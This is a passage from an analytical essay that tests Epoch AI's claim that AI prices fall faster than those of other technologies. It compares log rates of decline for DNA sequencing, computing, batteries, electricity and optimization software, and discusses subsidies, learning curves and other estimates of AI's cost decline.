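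Epoch's "ever fell" claim, from the web description of Emberson and Roodman's report, depends on the periods compared. The passage Tabarrok quotes extends the claim to any transformative technology "in history", but the rate it gives is a three-year average. The fairest comparison is therefore with another technology's three-year period, and a comparison with a single year is a harder test for Epoch's claim.

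### The fastest years of DNA sequencing

DNA sequencing is AI's strongest rival in the comparison, because laboratories switched to much cheaper machines partway through the period covered. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, lists the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome at NHGRI's centers from 2001 to 2022. The cost fell 21-fold in one year, from $7,147,571 in October 2007 to $342,502 in October 2008, compared with AI's average of 13-fold a year. It fell by more than half in three of those four quarters, while AI's price has fallen 47% in an average quarter.

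The table shows the largest falls over periods of different lengths, calculated from the same list. The last column shows how far AI's price would fall over each period if it fell at a steady 13-fold a year.

| Length | Dates | Cost per genome | Cost per million bases | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | October 2007 to October 2008 | 21-fold | 104-fold | 13-fold |
| 18 months | October 2007 to April 2009 | 46-fold | 231-fold | 47-fold |
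| 2 years | October 2007 to October 2009 | 102-fold | 508-fold | 169-fold |
| 3 years | April 2007 to April 2010 | 287-fold | 1,435-fold | 2,197-fold |

The cost of sequencing a genome fell faster than AI's average rate for a year, at about the same rate for the next eighteen months, and more slowly after that. In its best three years, it fell by an average of 6.6-fold a year, a log rate of 1.89. In log terms, AI's price has fallen about 1.35 times as fast as that, not four times as fast.

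The comparison is closer when sequencing is measured by cost per million bases. Dividing the cost per genome by 3,000 (the genome's size in millions of bases) and by NHGRI's figure for how many times each base is read (six on the old machines and 30 on the new ones) gives about $397 per million bases in October 2007 and $3.81 a year later. On this measure, the cost of sequencing fell faster than the cost of AI for more than two years. Even over its best three years, it fell an average of 11.3-fold a year, faster than Epoch's results for AI on game puzzles, which range from 7- to 10-fold.

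The claim that the cost of AI fell faster than the cost of DNA sequencing ever did is wrong for single years. It holds for three-year periods, by a wide margin for the cost per genome and a narrow margin for the cost per million bases.

Part of the fall in sequencing's best year comes from a change in how NHGRI recorded costs. From January 2008 onward, its figures cover only the new machines, so a change that took laboratories many months shows up in one quarter. The later figures are also for a different product, a genome assembled using an existing reference genome, which takes fewer readings than assembling one without a reference. Starting in January 2008 avoids this break. From then, the cost of a genome fell 13.2-fold in the first year, which ties with AI given how Epoch rounded its figure, and 5.3-fold a year over three years.

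These are sequencing's best periods, picked from two decades of data, while AI's 13-fold fall is an average. AI costs have also fallen faster than that at times. The cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year, and the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold in under eighteen months. The cost of a genome never fell that fast over a comparable period, although the cost of sequencing a million bases fell more than 75-fold in one year.

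### The fastest periods in computing, batteries and electricity

The published figures for computing are averages over decades. In the 2007 version of his study, Nordhaus found the fastest decline between 1985 and 1995, when the price of computation fell at a log rate of 0.74, or about 2.1-fold a year. AI's price has fallen 3.4 times as fast. In the earlier version, the fastest decline was slower, at 340-fold between 1990 and 2000, and AI's price has fallen 4.4 times as fast as that.

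These averages are enough for the three-year test, even without yearly figures. At 0.74 a year, the price of computation fell about 1,700-fold between 1985 and 1995, its best decade. AI at its average rate gets more than 2,000 times cheaper in three years. Computing could have matched that in three years of the decade only if its price had risen over the other seven. A 13-fold fall in a single year is harder to rule out, because it would fit within the decade's 1,700-fold fall.

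Batteries and electricity fell so little in price compared with AI that the choice of years could hardly change the result. Batteries became about 100 times cheaper in 33 years, a drop that would take AI 22 months at its average rate. Electricity became 46 times cheaper over 81 years, which would take AI 18 months.

A 13-fold fall in a single year, a drop of 92%, is arithmetically possible in both records but very unlikely. For batteries, it would mean that prices fell less than eightfold over the other 32 years, yet Ziegler and Trancik found that they dropped by an average of 13% a year for more than two decades. The research firm BloombergNEF described a 20% drop in battery prices in 2024 as the largest since 2017.

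### Where a record starts

Another way to compare records from different eras is to line them up by age, so that AI's third year is compared with electricity's third year. Bond did this in its chart of electricity, computer memory and ChatGPT. Each price starts at 100% in "year zero", the first year with available data, and the horizontal axis counts years from there.

Each technology's starting year depends on when someone began recording its price, which can make the price appear to fall faster or more slowly. If the first recorded price is for a prototype or a luxury product, the record includes a steep early fall as the technology moves to ordinary production. A record that begins after that move misses the fall. If a record begins long before the breakthrough that made the technology cheap, the slow early years lower the average rate of decline.

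The choice of years makes a large difference for computing. Epoch's series starts in 1940, just before electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. Nordhaus also estimated the cost of calculating by hand in 1850, and from then to 2006 the price fell by a factor of about seven trillion. That is a larger total fall than in Epoch's period, but the log rate is only 0.19 per year. Compared with that rate, AI's costs would be falling 13 times as fast as computing's, instead of six times.

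NHGRI's sequencing record starts in 2001 because that year the institute and its centers agreed on a way to report costs. Laboratories had by then been sequencing DNA for more than two decades. Wetterstrand and LoTempio trace the budget of the Human Genome Project, the effort to read the first human genome, to a 1988 estimate of $3 billion, or about $1 per base. Starting from that estimate would lower sequencing's log rate to 2022 from 0.59 to about 0.46. The comparison is rough because the $3 billion was a planned budget and covered a more carefully finished genome than NHGRI's figures do.

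Aligning Epoch's technologies by age widens AI's lead over DNA sequencing and slightly narrows its lead over computing. The cost of sequencing a genome fell ninefold between September 2001 and October 2006, the first five years of NHGRI's record. That is a log rate of 0.43, and AI's price has fallen nearly six times as fast. In computing's first decade, from 1940 to 1950, the price fell about 109-fold by Nordhaus's earlier figures, and AI's price has fallen 5.4 times as fast.

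AI's starting point is also open to dispute. Researchers had been building language models for years before GPT-3's full release, but those models had no market price to track.

Bond's chart is also hard to read at low prices, because its vertical axis shows the percentage of the original price that remains, and the lines almost overlap below 1%. A price that falls 13-fold a year is down to 0.6% after two years, while computing, at its average rate, takes about eleven years to reach 1%. A reader can see which price dropped first, but would need a logarithmic axis to see which kept dropping.

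### Where a record ends

TechSpot cautions that Epoch's computing data end in 2001 and its electricity data in 1973, so the comparison misses later developments. Computing and electricity prices both fell more slowly after those dates, so including the later years would make AI's lead over both larger.

The long fall in electricity prices ended at almost exactly the point where Epoch's series ends. The oil crisis of 1973 raised fuel prices, and power companies then faced high interest rates and cost overruns on new nuclear plants. American households paid about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1983, roughly a quarter more than in 1973 after inflation. In 2024 they paid about 16.5 cents, slightly less than the 1973 price in real terms, so the half century after 1973 added almost nothing to the total fall.

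*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using processor prices and standard speed tests. The cost of computation on ordinary processors fell 1.57-fold a year from 2000 to 2005, 1.23-fold a year from 2005 to 2015 and only 1.03-fold a year from 2015 to 2022. These yearly multiples are converted from the paper's rates, which are in base-10 logarithms.

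Until about 2004, smaller transistors also used less power, so a chip could hold more of them and run faster without overheating. When shrinking transistors no longer cut their power use enough to prevent overheating, clock speeds stalled and manufacturers added more processing cores instead. Extra cores speed up a program only if it can divide its work among them.

The near-halt after 2015 is less certain than it looks, because Coyle and Hampton averaged four speed tests and the cost of computation rose on one of them. On the other three, it fell by an average of about 9% a year. Chip shortages during the pandemic also pushed up prices toward the end of the period. Graphics processors, which run most AI models, kept improving faster, at about 1.21-fold a year. All these figures are for chips, while Nordhaus priced whole computers, so joining the two records gives only an approximate result.

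Sequencing costs fell more slowly after the new machines had spread. The average of the quarterly figures fell from about $1,264 per genome in 2017 to $689 in 2021, or 14% a year, which is close to the long-run pace of batteries. Epoch's multiple of four probably includes these slow years; if the data had ended in October 2011, the multiple would have been only 2.7.

The table below compares AI's log rate of 2.55 with the other technologies' log rates over different periods of the same histories. Epoch's periods come first for each technology, and the other rows are calculated from the figures above.

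| Technology and period | Log rate per year | AI's multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 1892–1973 | 0.047 | 54 |
| Electricity, 1892–2024 | 0.029 | about 87 |
| Computing, 1940–2001 | 0.44 | 5.8 |
| Computing, 1940–2022 | 0.38–0.40 | 6.3–6.8 |
| Computing, 1985–1995 | 0.74 | 3.4 |
| Sequencing (genome), 2001–2022 | 0.59 | 4.4 |
| Sequencing (genome), 2001–2011 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Sequencing (genome), 2017–2021 | 0.15 | 17 |

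The range for computing from 1940 to 2022 depends on whether the later years follow ordinary processors or graphics processors.

Battery prices are the least sensitive to the final year. In BloombergNEF's yearly survey, they rose for the first time in 2022, by 7% after inflation, because lithium and other materials became more expensive. They then fell 14% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. If Epoch had ended its comparison in 2022, the multiple would have been about 19 instead of 18.

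### Extrapolating AI's rate

DNA sequencing also shows the risk of projecting a fast rate forward. Sequencing a genome cost $31,512 in April 2010, after the cost had fallen 6.6-fold a year for three years. At that pace, it would have cost about $720 by April 2012, but it actually cost $5,901, about eight times as much. The earlier huge drop came from laboratories replacing old machines with new ones, a switch they could make only once.

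AI's three measured years might be a spurt like sequencing's best three years, which had a log rate about 3.2 times sequencing's average for the whole record. If AI's current rate is equally exceptional, its long-run log rate would be about 0.8, or 2.2-fold a year. AI would still rank first, but it would be getting cheaper only about 1.35 times as fast as sequencing. This calculation is only an illustration, because one earlier spurt is too little evidence for a forecast.

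A slowdown can also be temporary. Nordhaus found that the price of computation fell at a log rate of 0.22 between 1975 and 1985, half its earlier pace. In the next decade the rate more than tripled, so prices fell faster than they had before the slowdown.

Cheaper chips alone can't keep AI's price falling at its current rate. The graphics processors in Coyle and Hampton's study improved at a log rate of 0.19 a year between 2015 and 2022, about 7% of AI's rate. If chips keep improving at about that rate, nearly all of a further 13-fold yearly decline would have to come from more efficient models, better use of the hardware or lower profit margins. Margins can shrink only so far, and nobody knows how much more efficient the models and the use of hardware can become.

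The cost of reaching a given score falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so Epoch's high average rate of decline also depends on models continuing to reach new scores. If that progress slowed, the average would probably fall toward the 4.7-fold yearly decline that Epoch found for two-year-old scores, even if AI companies kept cutting costs as well as they do now.

In its earlier study of token prices, Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not persist. Roodman and Bye don't predict how long the 13-fold rate will last.

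## Whether the five prices measure comparable things

Each of Epoch's five series has its own unit, such as an answer at a set level of accuracy or a kilowatt-hour of energy. Dividing one log rate by another cancels the units, so the calculation works for any two goods. But some of these prices can fall for reasons that don't affect the others.

### Paying for results and paying for physical units

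An AI company can make an answer cheaper by getting more calculations for its money, by needing fewer calculations or by accepting less profit. Nordhaus's computing series measures only the price of a calculation. If a programmer finds a way to solve a problem with a tenth of the calculations, the solution costs a tenth as much, but the series doesn't change.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts how many operations per second a dollar buys, after inflation, on the chips that run most AI models. A new model that needs half as many operations per answer would halve the cost of the answer without changing the figures in that chart.

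Battery prices leave out durability. A battery that costs $100 per kilowatt-hour of capacity and lasts 1,000 charges stores energy for about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it lasts 4,000 charges, the cost drops to 2.5 cents, although the price of capacity hasn't changed. Suppose that batteries came to last ten times as long between 1991 and 2024. Their log rate per unit of energy stored would then be 0.21 instead of 0.14, and AI's multiple would be 12 instead of 18. (The tenfold figure is only an illustration.)

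For computing, linear programming provides good evidence of how much software can add. It is a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest production schedule for a factory with limited machines and materials. People have solved linear programs by computer since the early 1950s, and some kept old software and timed it against new.

The best-known case appears in *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by scientific advisers to the US president. The German mathematician Martin Grötschel told them about a production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and software of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute. Eighty-two years is 43 million minutes, so the improvement was about 43 million-fold. Grötschel put about 1,000-fold of this down to faster processors and 43,000-fold down to better algorithms. The log rate, calculated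 from these figures, is:

ln 43,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.17

Faster processors alone would give a rate of 0.46, close to Nordhaus's long-run rate of 0.44 for computing. AI's price has fallen about 5.5 times as fast as processors improved in this example, but only 2.2 times as fast as the time to solve the problem fell.

The 82-year running time was calculated rather than observed, and the numbers match a test described in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017). Robert Bixby, a co-founder of the optimization software company Gurobi, reports that the 1988 version of a program called CPLEX took 29.8 days to solve the problem on a PC that was modern in 2002, when the run began. The 2003 version solved it on the same kind of machine in 59.1 seconds, so the test directly measured a software speedup of about 43,500 times. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, a round estimate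 of how much slower computers were in 1988, gives 82 years.

A single problem is thin evidence, and this one was a favorable choice. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) gives average speedups over many problems between 1988 and 2004. Algorithms became 3,300 times faster and machines 1,600 times faster, for a combined speedup of 5.28 million times, or a log rate of 0.97 per year.

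Progress has been just as striking in mixed-integer programming, where some of the quantities have to be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send. Bixby found that software alone had made these problems over 1.3 million times faster to solve since 1991. He also estimated that new software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a new machine. These figures imply that machines became about 4,300 times faster, and that software and machines together made solving the problems more than five billion times faster. That is a log rate of about 0.9 over a quarter of a century, compared with 0.64 for DNA sequencing over a slightly shorter period.

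A more recent study, *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022), found much slower progress. It compared the best solvers from the start and end of that period. Hardware had become about 20 times faster. Algorithms had become about nine times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for mixed-integer ones.

The log rates and multiples in this table are calculations from the published figures.

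| What improved | Period | Log rate per year | AI's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computation (Nordhaus) | 1940–2001 | 0.44 | 5.8 |
| One linear program, hardware only | 1988–2003 | 0.46 | 5.5 |
| One linear program, hardware and software | 1988–2003 | 1.17 | 2.2 |
| Average linear program, hardware and software | 1988–2004 | 0.97 | 2.6 |
| Mixed-integer programs, hardware and software | 1991–2017 | about 0.9 | about 3 |
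| Linear programs, hardware and software | 2001–2020 | 0.27 | 9 |
| Mixed-integer programs, hardware and software | 2001–2020 | 0.36 | 7 |

The results for linear programs differ partly because progress slowed. Bixby wrote in 2017 that the algorithms had improved little since 2004. For mixed-integer programs, the difference comes more from the choice of problems. Koch and colleagues say that their averages considerably underestimate the progress, because new programs can solve in seconds many problems that the old ones couldn't solve in any reasonable time. One standard collection has 149 problems that none of the old programs solved within 24 hours. A researcher who includes such problems has to decide how long to let the old program run, and can get almost any speed-up by letting it run longer.

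Epoch's AI figure has some of the same features. Koch and colleagues used whichever program was fastest on each problem, much as Epoch used whichever model was cheapest for each score. They also describe how a problem first goes from unsolvable to solvable, almost always because of better algorithms. Its solution time then falls steadily until people regard the problem as easy, and after that it falls mostly because of faster hardware. Nobody could solve one huge linear program when it came out in 2008. Solving it took 139 days in 2009 and, by the time of the study, 16.5 hours on a larger computer.

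Epoch found the same slowdown in AI. The cost of reaching a given score falls more slowly over time, to a rate of 4.7-fold a year two years after a model first reaches it. Tests near the limit of what models can do will therefore show a faster decline than older, easier tests. The cost of a two-year-old AI score falls only about 1.6 times as fast as the cost of solving the average linear program did from 1988 to 2004.

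These all measure speed, whereas Epoch compares prices. Converting the 1988–2003 case to a price means replacing the thousandfold gain in processor speed with the fall in the price of computation. Nordhaus's figures for overlapping decades give log rates of 0.58 and 0.74 for that fall. Adding 0.71 for the better algorithms gives a total of 1.3 to 1.45, so AI's multiple would be about 1.8 to 2.

Even this case, chosen because it was so dramatic, falls well short of 2.55. Epoch's ranking therefore holds, but the multiple of six for computing is so high largely because the AI series counts better software and the computing series doesn't. This objection applies less to the multiple of four for DNA sequencing, because that series tracks the cost of a finished genome, which laboratories could reduce by any method.

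Computing is an input to AI, so AI's price falls partly because computing's does. In logarithms, the rate of change in an answer's price is the sum of the rates for the price of a calculation, the number of calculations per answer and the seller's markup. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a paper from MIT, estimates a similar split. Unless software gets worse or markups rise, AI has to get cheaper at least as fast as the chips it runs on, so the result of comparing it with today's chips would be almost certain in advance. But Epoch's computing record ends in 2001, so the declines it compares don't include the same years of chip progress. By Coyle and Hampton's figures for graphics processors, today's chips also account for little of AI's decline.

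### Losses, subsidies and profit margins

Lehr objected under Roodman and Bye's summary that investors cover AI companies' losses. If so, a falling price could reflect growing subsidies as well as better technology.

A subsidy changes the level of a price, but it changes the rate of decline only if the subsidy itself changes. Suppose a company always charges half of what an answer costs it. If the cost falls from $1 to 10 cents, the price falls from 50 cents to 5 cents, which is also tenfold. In general:

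log rate of price = log rate of cost + yearly fall in ln(price ÷ cost)

If AI's costs had fallen at a log rate of only 2.0 a year while prices fell at 2.55, the ratio of price to cost would have had to fall at 0.55 a year. Over the three years that Epoch measured, that adds up to 1.65, which is about a fivefold fall (e^1.65 ≈ 5.2). Companies would have had to go, for example, from charging one and a half times their costs to charging less than a third of them. For AI's costs to have fallen only at the rate of DNA sequencing, the ratio would have had to fall about 300-fold.

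OpenAI's accounts show no such fall. The first two rows of the next table use audited figures from Zitron (2026), *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The third uses figures from 龙 (2026), *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* ("Cash burn and revenue both triple: OpenAI's first-quarter figures highlight AI's profit problem"). Cost of revenue is the direct cost of providing the service, mostly inference. Total operating costs also include research, training, marketing and administration. The ratios are calculated from these figures.

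| Period | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Revenue ÷ cost of revenue | Revenue ÷ total operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $2.65 billion | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 2025 | $13.07 billion | $7.5 billion | 1.74 | 0.38 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | $3.5 billion | 1.63 | 0.38 |

OpenAI's revenue exceeded the direct cost of its service in every period, and the ratio of revenue to direct cost was higher in early 2026 than in 2024. But the company lost $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to 张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* ("OpenAI's rapid growth hits the brakes"). Revenue covered 35% of total costs that quarter, a higher share than in 2024.

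These figures allow a rough version of Lehr's suggested test, adding the losses back in. OpenAI's total costs were 3.4 times its revenue in 2024 and 2.8 times in the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying its prices by those ratios would make them fall slightly faster, by about an extra 0.09 a year in log terms. The test is crude because most of the losses come from research and training future models. It also leaves out 2023, the first year of Epoch's measurements.

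Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has come closer to covering its costs. Its revenue was about 74% of its operating costs in the first quarter of 2026, 109% in the second and 97% in the third, calculated from figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company mainly blamed the third-quarter loss on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and on $2 billion of charges for matching donations. Investors haven't had to cover much so far, since Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

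The high cost of computing shows how a margin can shrink while prices keep falling. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on computing in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. That spending covers more than serving customers, so the ratio isn't a profit margin. If it were, it would have to keep falling at the same rate for nearly nine quarters to produce the fivefold fall.

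A company can also cut a price fivefold at once. 张 reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in late July 2026, under pressure from cheaper open models and other competitors. Luna is the newer model in Epoch's best-known example. If Epoch's figure of 0.04 cents an answer reflects the lower price, the same answer cost about 0.2 cents before the cut, and the price had fallen about 145-fold from o3 instead of 725-fold. That is still faster than Epoch's average, but a single pricing decision would account for a large part of the report's most quoted number.

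Company accounts are also limited as evidence here because they mix old and new models. If a seller charged ten times its cost for each new ability and twice its cost three years later, the price-to-cost ratio for every ability would fall fivefold. Yet the company's overall margin could stay the same, since new abilities with high markups would keep replacing old ones. This example is consistent with Roodman and Bye's suggestion that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance. So healthy overall margins count against a growing subsidy, but they don't rule out shrinking premiums as a cause of the falling prices.

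The cost of matching scores that models first reached two years earlier is a better guide to technical progress, because competition has had time to reduce the premium for new capabilities. Even that cost falls more than twice as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing did.

The comparison series also differ in whether they include profits. NHGRI recorded what sequencing cost its centers, while the battery and electricity figures are prices customers paid.

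### Counting in years and counting in units produced

Epoch measures every decline per year. Engineers and economists often measure declines per doubling of production instead, following Wright's law. If a price falls by a share L with each doubling of cumulative production, then after n doublings:

price = starting price × (1 − L)^n

The learning rate, L, is the fraction by which the price falls each time the market doubles in size. Ziegler and Trancik put it at about 20% for lithium-ion batteries, measuring market size by storage capacity. At that rate, a 100-fold fall in price takes 20.6 doublings, because 0.8^20.6 is about 0.01. Over the 33 years of Epoch's record, that is an average of one doubling every 1.6 years.

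A technology can therefore get cheaper quickly because it has a high learning rate or because its production doubles often. Epoch's multiples combine the two effects. If battery makers had doubled their cumulative output every six months with the same 20% learning rate, the price would have fallen at a log rate of 0.45 a year, about as fast as computing's.

AI production has grown quickly, judging by spending on computing, which is a crude measure of it. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

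Converting spending into output requires choosing a unit, and the choice makes a large difference. One option is to count answers of a fixed quality. If spending grows three- to fourfold a year and each dollar buys 13 times as many of these answers each year, output grows 39- to 52-fold a year. If growth has been steady, cumulative output grows at the same pace and doubles between five and six times a year. A 13-fold yearly fall in price is then a 36–38% fall per doubling of cumulative output.

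The other option is to measure output by counting calculations. Chips deliver about 1.21 times as many calculations per dollar each year, and spending grows three- to fourfold, so the number of calculations grows 3.6- to 4.8-fold a year. Cumulative output then doubles only about twice a year, and the price of an answer falls 67–75% with each doubling.

| | Price fall per doubling of output | AI's rate compared with batteries |
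|---|---|---|
| Lithium batteries | 20% | |
| AI, output counted in answers | 36–38% | about 2 times |
| AI, output counted in calculations | 67–75% | 5 to 6 times |

The last column compares falls in the logarithm of the price, as Epoch does in its yearly comparison. AI's lead over batteries shrinks from 18-fold to between twofold and sixfold when measured per doubling instead of per year. Most of the original gap comes from how fast AI companies have expanded.

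This estimate is very rough because it uses only two companies, and much of their spending goes to training and research. The version that counts answers is also partly circular, because a lower price means the same spending counts as more output. As long as spending doesn't shrink, that version cannot show a price fall of more than 50% per doubling, however fast AI improves.

Wright's law also doesn't show whether higher production causes lower prices. Companies may learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, or customers may buy more of it because it has become cheaper. Research can lower the price independently of production, as it largely did for batteries. An AI company can copy a finished model at almost no cost, so the link between producing more and learning more is less obvious than in a factory.

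None of this contradicts Epoch's claim, which is about how fast prices fall over calendar time. A customer who wants to know what an answer will cost next year doesn't need to know how many answers the industry has sold. The distinction between time and sales volume matters more for projecting the trend forward. If AI follows a fixed learning rate per answer, its price should fall at a rate proportional to the growth in spending. If that growth slowed from three- or fourfold a year to 1.5-fold, AI's price would fall about 2.1- to 2.6-fold a year instead of 13-fold.

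### Technologies missing from the comparison

Two of Epoch's four comparison technologies, batteries and electricity, are energy technologies whose prices fell slowly, so comparing AI with them produces the largest multiples. The claim about "any other transformative technology" depends on how AI compares with the technologies whose prices fell fastest, including those that Epoch left out.

Adding solar panels wouldn't change the comparison much. Robeco says that the cost of a solar module fell by more than 99% over 30 years, as did the cost of a transistor. A fall of exactly 99% would be a log rate of 0.15 per year. AI's rate would be about 17 times that, close to the multiple for batteries.

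The price of light is a useful check on the price of electricity, because power companies' early customers were mostly buying light. In a study from the 1990s, Nordhaus found that the price of a given amount of light fell more than 3,000-fold between 1800 and 1992, after inflation, a log rate of only about 0.04. During Epoch's period for electricity, 1892 to 1973, the price of light fell faster than the price of electricity, because filament bulbs came to produce roughly five times as much light from the same power. Adding that gain raises electricity's log rate from 0.047 to about 0.067 and lowers AI's multiple of that rate from 54 to about 38.

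Data storage and internet bandwidth would be stronger comparisons. In 1980 Seagate sold a 5-megabyte hard drive for about $1,500, or $300,000 per gigabyte. By 2010 a terabyte drive cost less than $100, or under 10 cents per gigabyte. The price per gigabyte fell about three-million-fold in 30 years, a log rate of 0.5. For bandwidth, the industry consultant William Norton recorded wholesale prices of about $1,200 a month per megabit per second in 1998 and 63 cents in 2015, a log rate of about 0.44. AI's log rate would be about 5 times that of storage and 6 times that of bandwidth.

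If the chart included these two, it would show several technologies with rates near those of computing and DNA sequencing, but AI's rate would still be much higher. Over long periods, optimization software probably comes closest to AI. Its combined log rate of about 0.9 or 1 is higher than that of any technology Epoch compared with AI.

Products that became free are harder to compare. Around 1990 a family paid more than $1,000 for a printed encyclopedia, and since 2001 anyone with an internet connection has been able to read Wikipedia for free. Measured per result, as AI's price is, the cost of looking up a fact fell almost to zero, and a logarithmic rate of decline has no upper limit as the final price approaches zero. Epoch can reasonably exclude such cases, since readers still pay for a device and a connection, and donors pay for the servers. But the claim that AI's price has fallen faster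 than that of any other technology depends on this choice about what counts as the same product.

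## Other estimates of AI's price decline and what they do to the ranking

AI ranks first as long as its price falls faster than the cost of DNA sequencing did on average. That requires a log rate above 0.64, or a fall of about 1.9-fold a year. AI ranks ahead of computing if the rate is above 0.43, or 1.5-fold a year. The thresholds for batteries and electricity are much lower, at 1.15-fold and 1.05-fold a year.

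Most estimates by other researchers are well above 1.9-fold. The main exception is Zhu's price index, which puts AI behind sequencing in its main version and behind computing when Zhu leaves out suspect benchmarks.

### Token prices up to early 2025

Epoch AI published its earlier study of token prices in March 2025. The researchers took scores that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks, tracked the lowest price per million tokens of any model that matched each score, and fitted a trend to each series. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the trends, the decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

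In the published price list, the slowest decline seems to be for a score of 71% on HumanEval, a programming test. Its price fell from $3.25 in June 2023 to 12 cents in December 2024, or 27-fold in eighteen months. The fastest seems to be for 53% on GPQA Diamond, which GPT-4o reached in May 2024. That price fell from $7.50 to 12 cents in seven months, or about 62-fold. The 900-fold figure is an extrapolation of that seven-month trend to a full year.

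The fitted trend can also differ from the actual prices. The lowest price for matching GPT-4's science score fell from $37.50 to 12 cents in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. The trend line starts higher, at $53, and ends lower, at 8 cents, which gives the study's figure of 40-fold a year.

The same list offers some support for Epoch's later account of the early years, which relied on "coarser evidence". GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a better model, cost $2 in March 2023. That is a 14-fold price drop per year, close to the 13-fold drop Epoch reported for later years, but the comparison uses only one score on one test.

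Even the slowest decline in the study has a log rate of 2.2, more than three times that of DNA sequencing. But the study tracks prices per token, and most of its data come from before reasoning models made answers much longer.

### Capability per parameter

A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing measured how much ability developers fit into a model of a given size. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and smaller models are usually cheaper to run. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), which later appeared in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, proposes this measure:

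capability density = parameters a reference model would need for the same performance ÷ parameters the model actually has

A model has a density of 2 if it has 3 billion parameters and performs as well as a reference model with 6 billion. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the group fitted its trend to 29 open models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the doubling time as 3.5 months. These figures imply that density grows 11- to 12-fold a year.

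That is almost exactly as fast as Epoch's price of thought falls, but the match is partly luck. Density would translate directly into price only if the cost of an answer were proportional to the number of parameters and nothing else changed. Chips also got cheaper, which lowers the price further, and reasoning models started using more tokens per answer, which raises it.

The trend also doesn't hold for every ability. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested the factual knowledge of 100 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. It rose by 0.13 points a month, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Newer models got better at reasoning and language for their size but didn't store more facts.

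A seller may therefore still need a model as large as before for a task that depends on recalling many facts. If the cost of running it fell only as fast as Coyle and Hampton found for graphics processors, a log rate of 0.19, AI would rank third, behind sequencing and computing. This is an extreme case, because sellers can also accept less profit or find cheaper ways to run a large model. Epoch's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so they provide little evidence about the price of recall.

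### The MIT study of benchmark costs

*The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT, comes closest to Epoch's 2026 method because it measures the cost of running a whole benchmark. The researchers multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available token prices. They took past prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025.

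Before estimating the trend, they dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. They then fitted this equation to the rest:

ln(cost of the run) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × time

The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). It stretches the scale near 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient b₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a fixed score. The log rates in the next table are calculated from the published results.

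| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4- to 11.5-fold | 1.67 |
| AIME-style mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3- to 25.9-fold | 2.46 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7- to 32-fold | 1.54 |

The paper summarizes these results as a price decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. On the science and mathematics tests, even at the low end of the interval, AI's price falls faster than that of DNA sequencing. The software estimate is based on only 13 data points, and its interval includes a price increase.

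These rates are lower than most of those in Epoch's 2025 study. Gundlach and his colleagues attribute the difference to counting the extra tokens that reasoning models use, leaving out the earliest years of the market, and having almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The estimated price decline also depends on which models are included. When the researchers included models that were poor value for money, the decline on GPQA Diamond slowed to 3.8-fold a year. For open-weight models alone, the central estimate was 1.2-fold a year, which would put AI third in the ranking, though the interval around it includes a price increase.

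The rate of decline also depends on the score a model has to reach. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. The lower figure is a log rate of 0.53, which is between the rates for computing and sequencing. So for tasks that an old, weak model could already do, AI got cheaper more slowly than sequencing did.

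### How much of the decline comes from better algorithms

The MIT researchers also split the decline into the effects of shrinking markups, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should leave its sellers little room for a markup. Comparing closed models with open ones gives a rough estimate of how much shrinking markups contributed. They divide the open-weight decline by the fall in hardware prices to get the contribution of better algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data and distillation.

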